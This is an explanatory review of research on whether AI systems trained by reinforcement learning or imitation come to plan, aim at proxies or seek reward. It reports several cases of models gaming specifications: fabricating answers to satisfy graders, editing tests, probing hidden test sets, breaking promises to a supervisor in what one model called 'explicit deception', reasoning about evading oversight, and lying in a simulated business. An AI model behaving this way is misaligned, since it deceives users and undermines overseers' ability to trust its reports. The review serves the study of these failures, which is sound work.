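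The theorem is about what information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it. An agent with a large enough set of stored tables, like the sixteen in the route-finding example, would satisfy the theorem's conditions without comparing plans.

### A planner that training found

The clearest evidence that training can produce a model that plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

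Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. It was *model-free*, meaning that its programmers had given it neither a model of the game's rules nor a search procedure. It had a memory that carried over from move to move, and it ran three rounds of computation before each move. To call it a planner, the researchers required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

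They first looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information.

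Together, the predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

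The researchers then tested whether these plans caused the agent's moves. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer edited, and edits to a box's path succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. Random edits of similar size succeeded on average no more than 34% of the time. The agent's plans also adapted in test levels where walls appeared or disappeared partway through, which is close to the closed-road test for a route-finder.

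*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network stores its plan in 59 *path channels*, grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box or the agent will move right from that square. The connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. Where routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

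When the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier rounds, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to strengthen the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

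Reward alone can produce a network that builds, revises and follows plans without being programmed to. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates plans consists mainly of individual examples, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that it forms them. The Sokoban setup is also unusually favourable to learned search, because every level is different, mistakes can be permanent, and the network has memory, time to compute and an internal layout that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

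### What the training signal leaves open

The Sokoban network's routes end at the targets. In training, the network earned reward by putting boxes on targets, so researchers cannot tell from these experiments whether it aims to fill targets or to earn reward. To distinguish two possible aims, they have to change the environment so that achieving one no longer achieves the other.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

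Each level also had a wall at the end, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a *critic*, a component that learns to predict future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two components had learned different proxies for the same reward, neither of which was the coin.

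Varying the coin's position in training made the agent go for it much more often, even when the researchers placed it randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere.

A little variety in training is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed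 only half of them.

These experiments show that training with a correct reward can produce a competent system that heads for something other than the rewarded outcome. They do not show that the system is a planner with the wrong aim, because a stored habit of running right and jumping over hazards could explain the CoinRun results. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

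Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect that planners, too, will aim at proxies. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out, as a child, that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary. A planner's aim can likewise be amortised computation, a conclusion stored during training that a certain proxy usually leads to reward. Complicated environments favour search, and they also make a planner more likely to aim at a proxy because doing so saves more computation there.

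### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a system on reward does not generally make reward its goal. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to pick up rubbish when it sees some. The robot may eventually learn that the button causes these changes. In Turner's view, this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not decisions about the button. The robot might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so could make it care about the button and put away less rubbish.

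The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not generally true of policy gradient methods. An update makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation. Several computations could produce those actions, and the reward does not specify which one the network will use.

Turner gives two replies to the selection argument. First, the same reasoning would imply that evolution made people pursue reproductive success, since it selected them for it, but it did not. Second, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Turner asks why we should expect a robot that works in a room with blue walls to learn to think about reward any more than about blue walls.

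Theorems show that some learning algorithms end up with a policy that maximises reward. Turner replies that these algorithms have to take account of every state, however remote. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a learner using such an algorithm would eventually go and get it. Real systems explore only a tiny part of what they could do, and many would destroy themselves if they tried everything.

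The evolution example shows that the inference is invalid, but not how often its conclusion is false. Turner accepts this and says only that the argument is too weak to establish its conclusion by itself. The second reply is stronger because it explains the CoinRun result, but it is limited because developers can stop a proxy from accompanying reward, as they did by moving a few coins. Each extra kind of training task removes more proxies.

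### A learner inside the learner

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the thesis fails even for these methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that runs a different learning algorithm.

In Branwen's example, a network chooses between two levers, and at first only the left one gives a high reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling the left lever indefinitely. The experimenter could instead train a network with memory, show it its past rewards, and swap the levers' rewards many times during training. When the rewards are swapped again after training, this network changes levers after a few low rewards, even though its weights are frozen.

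A few losses are enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just been swapped. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99. A loss on the left lever, previously the good one, is four times as likely if a swap has happened, so each loss multiplies the odds by 4. After three losses in a row, the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. After four, they are 256 to 99, or 72%, and switching is the better choice. Training that rewards good play favours a network that approximates this calculation and therefore switches when the better lever changes.

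Branwen is right that the training algorithm's simplicity does not limit what the trained network can do. The Sokoban planner also came from a model-free algorithm. But the network can follow the reward without calculating probabilities. A stored rule to change levers after four straight losses would produce the same behaviour in this run, and Branwen notes that a rule needing little compute could replace the learned algorithm. The example also cannot test for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the game has no task apart from collecting the reward. The network tracks a number it receives as input, which is different from pursuing the signal that adjusts its weights.

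*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that more varied training should favour a general motive to score well over narrow habits. In an unfamiliar environment, a model may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out which actions would score well. If it takes those actions because they will score well, training strengthens that motive. Narrow habits may still be enough if developers use only a few types of reward, since the model then needs only one motive for each type.

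The essay describes three kinds of system that could all earn the maximum reward. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something close to it such as being the version that developers deploy. *Schemers* want something else in the long run and earn reward because it helps them gain influence. *Kludges* combine many narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the best-scoring versions of all three would behave the same way during training. Which kind training produces therefore depends on factors other than reward, such as which is simplest to represent, which runs fastest, and what the network was like before reinforcement learning began.

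### Starting from scratch and starting from a language model

The selection argument shows that rewarding outcomes on varied problems can produce a planner in a network trained from scratch, if the network has enough memory and time to compute and if training can reach a working search procedure through small improvements. It does not guarantee that this will happen in a particular network. If it does, the planner will aim at something that correlated with reward during training, which need not be the reward itself or what the developers intended.

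During pre-training, a language model learns from a vast amount of text in which people weigh options, make plans and correct mistakes, so reinforcement learning does not have to build these procedures from scratch. In the shortcut example, this is like starting with *p* at 0.2 instead of 0.0001. Written reasoning also gives the model memory between steps and more time to compute, both of which favour search on Hubinger and colleagues' account.

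Language models also learn about reward in pre-training, before they receive any. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analysed systems that start from a pre-trained language model, and has since withdrawn one of its arguments because it does not hold for them. The argument was that reward is unlikely to become one of a system's main aims, because those aims form early in reinforcement learning, before the system has any concept of reward. A language model's training text describes reward and AI systems that seek it, so thoughts about reward can be present from the first update and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

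Pre-training can also reduce the pressure towards search. It gives a model ready-made responses to a wide range of situations. If these already score well, the model gains less from working out the consequences of its actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that pre-training still substantially shapes how current language models behave after reinforcement learning, and that their behaviour is far from optimal for earning reward. It predicts that the influence of imitation will shrink as developers apply more reinforcement learning.

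## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning act for the sake of reward?

A language model can earn reward by cheating, for example by writing code that works only on the inputs in the test file. But it may not be cheating for the sake of the reward. It may be repeating a trick it has learned, or it may have worked out what the *grader* would accept. A grader is any program, model or person that scores or monitors a model's output, during training or afterwards.

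### Tricks, reasoning about graders and reward-seeking

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of a task or test in a way its designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests with `pytest.mark.skip`, which makes a Python testing tool skip them. A model can learn this habit without ever reasoning about reward, in which case the habit is a cached behaviour.

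*Metagaming* means reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the scenario in the prompt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) introduced this use of the term in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They describe a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that faced an impossible programming task. Its chain of thought included reasoning about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround. Such reasoning need not change what a model does, since a model could reason about hidden tests and still honestly report that the task is impossible.

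*Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Suppose a user prefers for-loops, but the model believes that the grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a more compact way to build a list in Python. A reward-seeker writes comprehensions, and it would switch to loops if it came to believe that loops scored higher. A reward-seeker may never cheat if its grader rewards good work.

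### Specification gaming increases with reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files is empty. The grading program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a customer-service model can choose not to send angry customers the link for rating its performance.

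The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models trained by reinforcement learning.

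The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so some may have learned similar exploits there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether this or a more general effect of learning to reason explained the increase, because they had no access to the training records. Greater ability also accounts for part of the increase. In the data-entry setting, some models without reinforcement learning made too little progress to cheat.

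Telling models not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated gaming in a setting where a model could log invalid sales to reach its quota, but it made less difference on programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer. Counts of specification gaming cannot show whether this pattern comes from a coding habit that persists despite instructions or from a model that prioritises passing the tests over following the instruction, since either would produce it.

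### Reasoning about graders increases too

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3's reasoning across *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both alignment and capability tests. In one test, it rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

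Successful cheating on the training tasks remained very rare over the same period, so frequent rewards for cheating are unlikely to have caused the increase.

The reasoning also predicted the model's actions poorly. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about its attitude to power, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. Metagaming increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

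The effect of later training differed between tests. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety records, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this stretch of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers do not know whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

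### Changing what a model believes about its grader

What a model writes about its grader doesn't reliably show which beliefs affect its behaviour, because it can leave out beliefs it acts on and state ones it doesn't. A better test is to change the beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). This is in effect the changed-consequences test, with the grader's approval as the consequence.

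The researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each set contained about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks without mentioning anyone's preferences.

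Let *f* be a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* its opposite. *G* is the grader, *D* is the opposing authority, and *R* is how often the model's code has feature *f*. The *grader gap* is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that sided with users.

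To combine results, the researchers replaced each rate *R* with its log-odds, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), because a rate near 0% can't fall much further and a rate near 100% can't rise much further. An 8-point increase adds 0.32 to the log-odds if it starts at 50%, and 1.69 if it starts at 90%.

The design needs an opposing authority because a model may otherwise assume that the authorities share a preference. In early experiments, the researchers changed beliefs about one authority at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model acting to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too. Documents that give users the opposite preference rule out this explanation. The model also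 cannot be imitating the documents, because they describe what the authorities prefer and never show an AI system adopting either style.

Højmark and colleagues set the grader against three authorities: users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They used three choices of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling an error or stopping the program.

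Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had already used invented documents in a similar way in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model beliefs about which responses reward models score highly, and it generalised to behaving in ways that would earn high scores. This showed that developers can produce such behaviour on purpose. The o3 experiments tested whether it also develops during ordinary reinforcement learning.

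### The grader gap grew during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, again before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average grader gap against each of the three opposing authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with an estimated probability of over 99.9% in each case that the increase was real. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If training had simply made o3 more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

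The increase was clear on short Python problems but less certain on a set of standard programming exercises, where the probability of an increase was 60% to 81%, depending on the opponent. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Because coding style is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment on honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps the two standards, so that the grader rewards honesty.

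In the main test, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a programming task. It can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor that it will never use it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
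| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In its reasoning for one response, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then predicted that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest answer. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but in the test about falsified records, the gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint.

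The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, so that belief did not create its dishonesty. The opposite belief had a large effect and made it honest. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

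### Checks on the method

To check that the method didn't always point to the grader, the researchers tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had fine-tuned to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. On comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

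The user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and fine-tuning did move it towards users. This is plausible, but it means the method did not identify every known loyalty.

A second check used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded the models for passing tests, and both learned to edit the tests. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

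This result is hard to explain with cached behaviours alone. A stored habit of editing test files would not make a model change how it builds lists when its beliefs about the grader change. Training on one kind of cheating apparently also strengthened a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards.

### What the experiments leave open

The main alternative explanation is that the model remembers only the grader's preference while coding, and so follows it without noticing any conflict. Later checkpoints mentioned the preferences from the documents more often while coding, and they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and not the other authority's. When the researchers asked directly, every checkpoint could usually state both preferences, but that does not show that it had both in mind while writing code.

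Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. It also did not require the model to recall both sides' preferences. So the experiments are stronger evidence that the grader's preferences gained influence than that the model usually knowingly overrode other people's wishes.

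The models might also have recognised the documents as fake. A search of about 80,000 responses found only one in which a model wrote that the information might be a false clue, though the search could not detect doubts that the models did not write down. The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning. The checkpoints again shifted towards the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow with training. Some models treated the stated conflict as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

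The design cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, because both behave the same way while a grader is present.

A third possibility is that training stored a general habit, such as "find out what the grader likes and do that". A model with this habit would track the grader's approval, changing its code whenever its beliefs about what the grader likes changed. It would not need to predict what approval leads to or compare it with other results. Reward-seeking in this study's sense is more flexible than a fixed trick, but it does not have to involve optimising outcomes.

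The evidence of an increase also comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Claude Fable 5, a released model. Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward on training tasks. Anthropic says the changes were mainly in habits of style and presentation.

### Turner's counter-case

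Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward does not generally become a trained system's goal, and maintains that this evidence does not refute that claim. Turner thinks the term "reward hacking" has caused confusion because people use it both for specification gaming and for trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. A model that copies expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to complete the task, but it has not tried to change the reward function.

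Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually from mild gaming to rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. This is good evidence that the model had little tendency to tamper. But a model could choose every action for the sake of reward and still leave the reward function alone, and Turner acknowledges that the study did not test for this.

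Turner also argues that a written remark such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating thoughts that its training text attributes to AI systems. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. The belief-changing experiments make the first reading less likely, because loose wording would not make a model's honesty depend on what it believes about the grader. The experiments do not distinguish between the other three readings.

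Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and has said he would give up this prediction if a single system met all three of his criteria.

| Turner's criterion | Closest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, over 70% of the time on varied tasks | In tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of responses | No |
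| The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations | The grader gap grew during o3's capabilities training | Largely |
| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | Redwood's models learned to edit the tests that scored them | Arguably, but only in models built to study cheating |

The 87% rate of broken promises is above 70%, but it does not meet the first criterion. Finishing the task and satisfying the grader required the same action in that test, so the model never had to give up one for the other. A simpler test comes closer to meeting the criterion, with a user asking for a random odd number while a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint answered 4, giving up the task for the reward, but this is one selected response to an artificial problem.

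On the third criterion, o3 checkpoints searched for and read the program that would grade them in up to a third of responses on some evaluations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. Reading a grader or its tests can help a model cheat, but it does not alter the reward signal. Editing the tests comes closer to tampering, since the tests determined the reward.

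No published system in this evidence meets all three criteria, so Turner's prediction has not been refuted. But the criteria require much more than reward-seeking. A model that lies when it believes the grader rewards lying can cause the harm developers worry about without tampering with its reward function.

Even if a reward optimiser appears, Turner doubts that reinforcement learning alone will be the cause, because pre-training text often describes AI systems that chase reward. Researchers could test this by pre-training a model on text that never mentions AI and seeing whether reinforcement learning still produces the behaviour. The o3 experiments did not include such a model, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a role that o3 first learned by imitating its pre-training text.

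## Does learning by imitation leave a model with only cached behaviour?

If o3 first learned to seek reward by imitating characters in its pre-training text, then imitation can teach a model more than phrasing. But there is a simple argument that imitation teaches only habits. Pre-training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and the model would gain nothing by trying to bring about some result.

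Suppose a developer trains a model on the routes that drivers chose after the bridge closed in the small town from the route-finding example. Of these drivers, 70% took the detour and 30% drove to the bridge out of habit. A model that gives these choices probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61. A model that gives the detour a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, although the detour is better every time. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the drivers' mistakes along with their good decisions. On this view, a model trained on human text acquires human habits and reasons from ends to means only where people do.

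### Byrnes on what imitation can and cannot do

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so when an AI system does, there must be an explanation of how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is "consequentialism", in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which it predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. Imitation is easy for a language model because the predicted token can serve directly as the output. People can't use their predictions this directly, because predicting what someone will say involves hearing, while saying it requires commands to the larynx.

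Byrnes claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pre-training, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older studies suggesting it contributes little may no longer apply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains under outcome rewards support this objection, though they do not show whether the training taught new methods or made existing ones more reliable.

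Byrnes argues that imitation stops being enough when a system has to go far beyond what people have worked out. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have in effect passed this test by inventing science and industry without any outside training data. The models would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so Byrnes argues that the selection has to depend on what works, and that over the centuries it would replace the influence of pre-training. On this argument, either language models remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, or developers change them into systems that pursue outcomes.

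Another thought experiment appears in the discussion of Byrnes's follow-up essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Developers remove all trace of linear algebra from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further, because the concepts build on one another and each forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of them from scratch. Any notes the model wrote would be more text to decipher. A person would take weeks to learn the subject, but the learning would change their brain, so they would come to understand their notes. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

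A reader replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers could absorb quickly. The reader agreed that current models were bad at this, so the dispute is about whether any text could explain a deep new concept to a model with frozen weights.

Even if Byrnes is right about this limit, a model may do more than repeat cached behaviour. Byrnes says that models show deep understanding of the concepts they learned in training. A model could use that understanding to compare the consequences of actions in a familiar field and still be unable to found a new one.

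### A trained assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose instead that imitation during pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character.

The account explains why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also starts expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. A stored habit of writing insecure code would not explain the change in conversation. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training does not make the model broadly malicious. Experiments on models'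 internal features also support the account. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human characters, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive.

Playing a character does not restrict a model to cached behaviour, because a character can have goals and make plans. In one simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Ruthless business people appear in pre-training text, so the model could have learned both the planning and the unscrupulous methods by imitation.

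Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. On what they call the operating-system view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters aimed to keep users engaged.

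The evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, trained assistants usually continue text much as pre-trained models do. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. This is evidence against the view that the network has goals of its own in every context. But in another experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant that it would help to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, its pre-trained counterpart typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

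Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. But they expect that a much larger increase could produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any character.

### Five routes from prediction to goals

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has listed five ways to get goal-directed behaviour from a language model:

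- **Imitating an agent.** The model continues text as a person pursuing a goal would.
- **Working back from a result.** Someone asks the model which action would have led to a stated result, as in "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ...".
- **Reasoning about consequences to predict better.** The model does this internally, and the tendency may carry over to other tasks in unpredictable ways.
- **Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.** The training may strengthen one of the other kinds of goal-directed behaviour or create a new one.
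- **An outer loop.** A separate program asks the model what each of several actions would lead to, then picks the action with the best predicted result.

Christiano sees little safety risk in imitating an agent, provided the agent is well-intentioned. He thinks goals that arise from prediction itself are more speculative but would be the most worrying. A model with such a goal might keep predicting well only because this served the goal, and it might also behave well when developers tested it.

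Christiano argues for this possibility by starting from a predictor's limited time and memory, which force it to choose what to think about and what to store for later. Training can fix these choices in advance or leave them to simple rules. But Christiano expects that a sufficiently powerful predictor could predict many kinds of text better by estimating the consequences of some of these choices. Gradient descent would then favour predictors that do this.

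This is the selection argument again, with accurate prediction as the outcome, so the earlier doubts about it still apply. The mechanism would also select internal computations by how much they help prediction, which is very different from choosing actions for their effects on the world. The argument does not explain why a mechanism that does the first would come to do the second.

Prediction can also require reasoning about consequences more directly. On an unfamiliar map, the model in the driver example cannot give the detour a probability of 0.7 until it has worked out which road is the detour. The loss therefore pushes the model to find out which route is better, even though it also stops the model from always choosing that route.

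In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from late 2023, one speaker conjectures that no system can predict planners well without running a similar planner itself. The other speaker, Alex Turner, accepts that models sometimes plan, but thinks planning is one routine among many and sees no good evidence for a goal inside the weights that persists across situations. GPT-4 might deceive someone in a simulated trading job, but if a user asks it for a poem, it presumably just writes the poem.

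### Copying a chess engine's evaluations

Chess is a hard case for the claim that imitation yields only habits, because developers can train a network to copy a program that certainly plans. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, researchers used positions from 10 million games played by people. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, a simple program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

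The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. The researchers also tested it on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament that used a separate rating scale.

| Player | Searches while playing? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
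| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the transformer had not simply memorised the answers. But it was rated 412 points below Stockfish, the engine it had learned from. Under the standard rating formula, it would score only about 9% of the available points against Stockfish.

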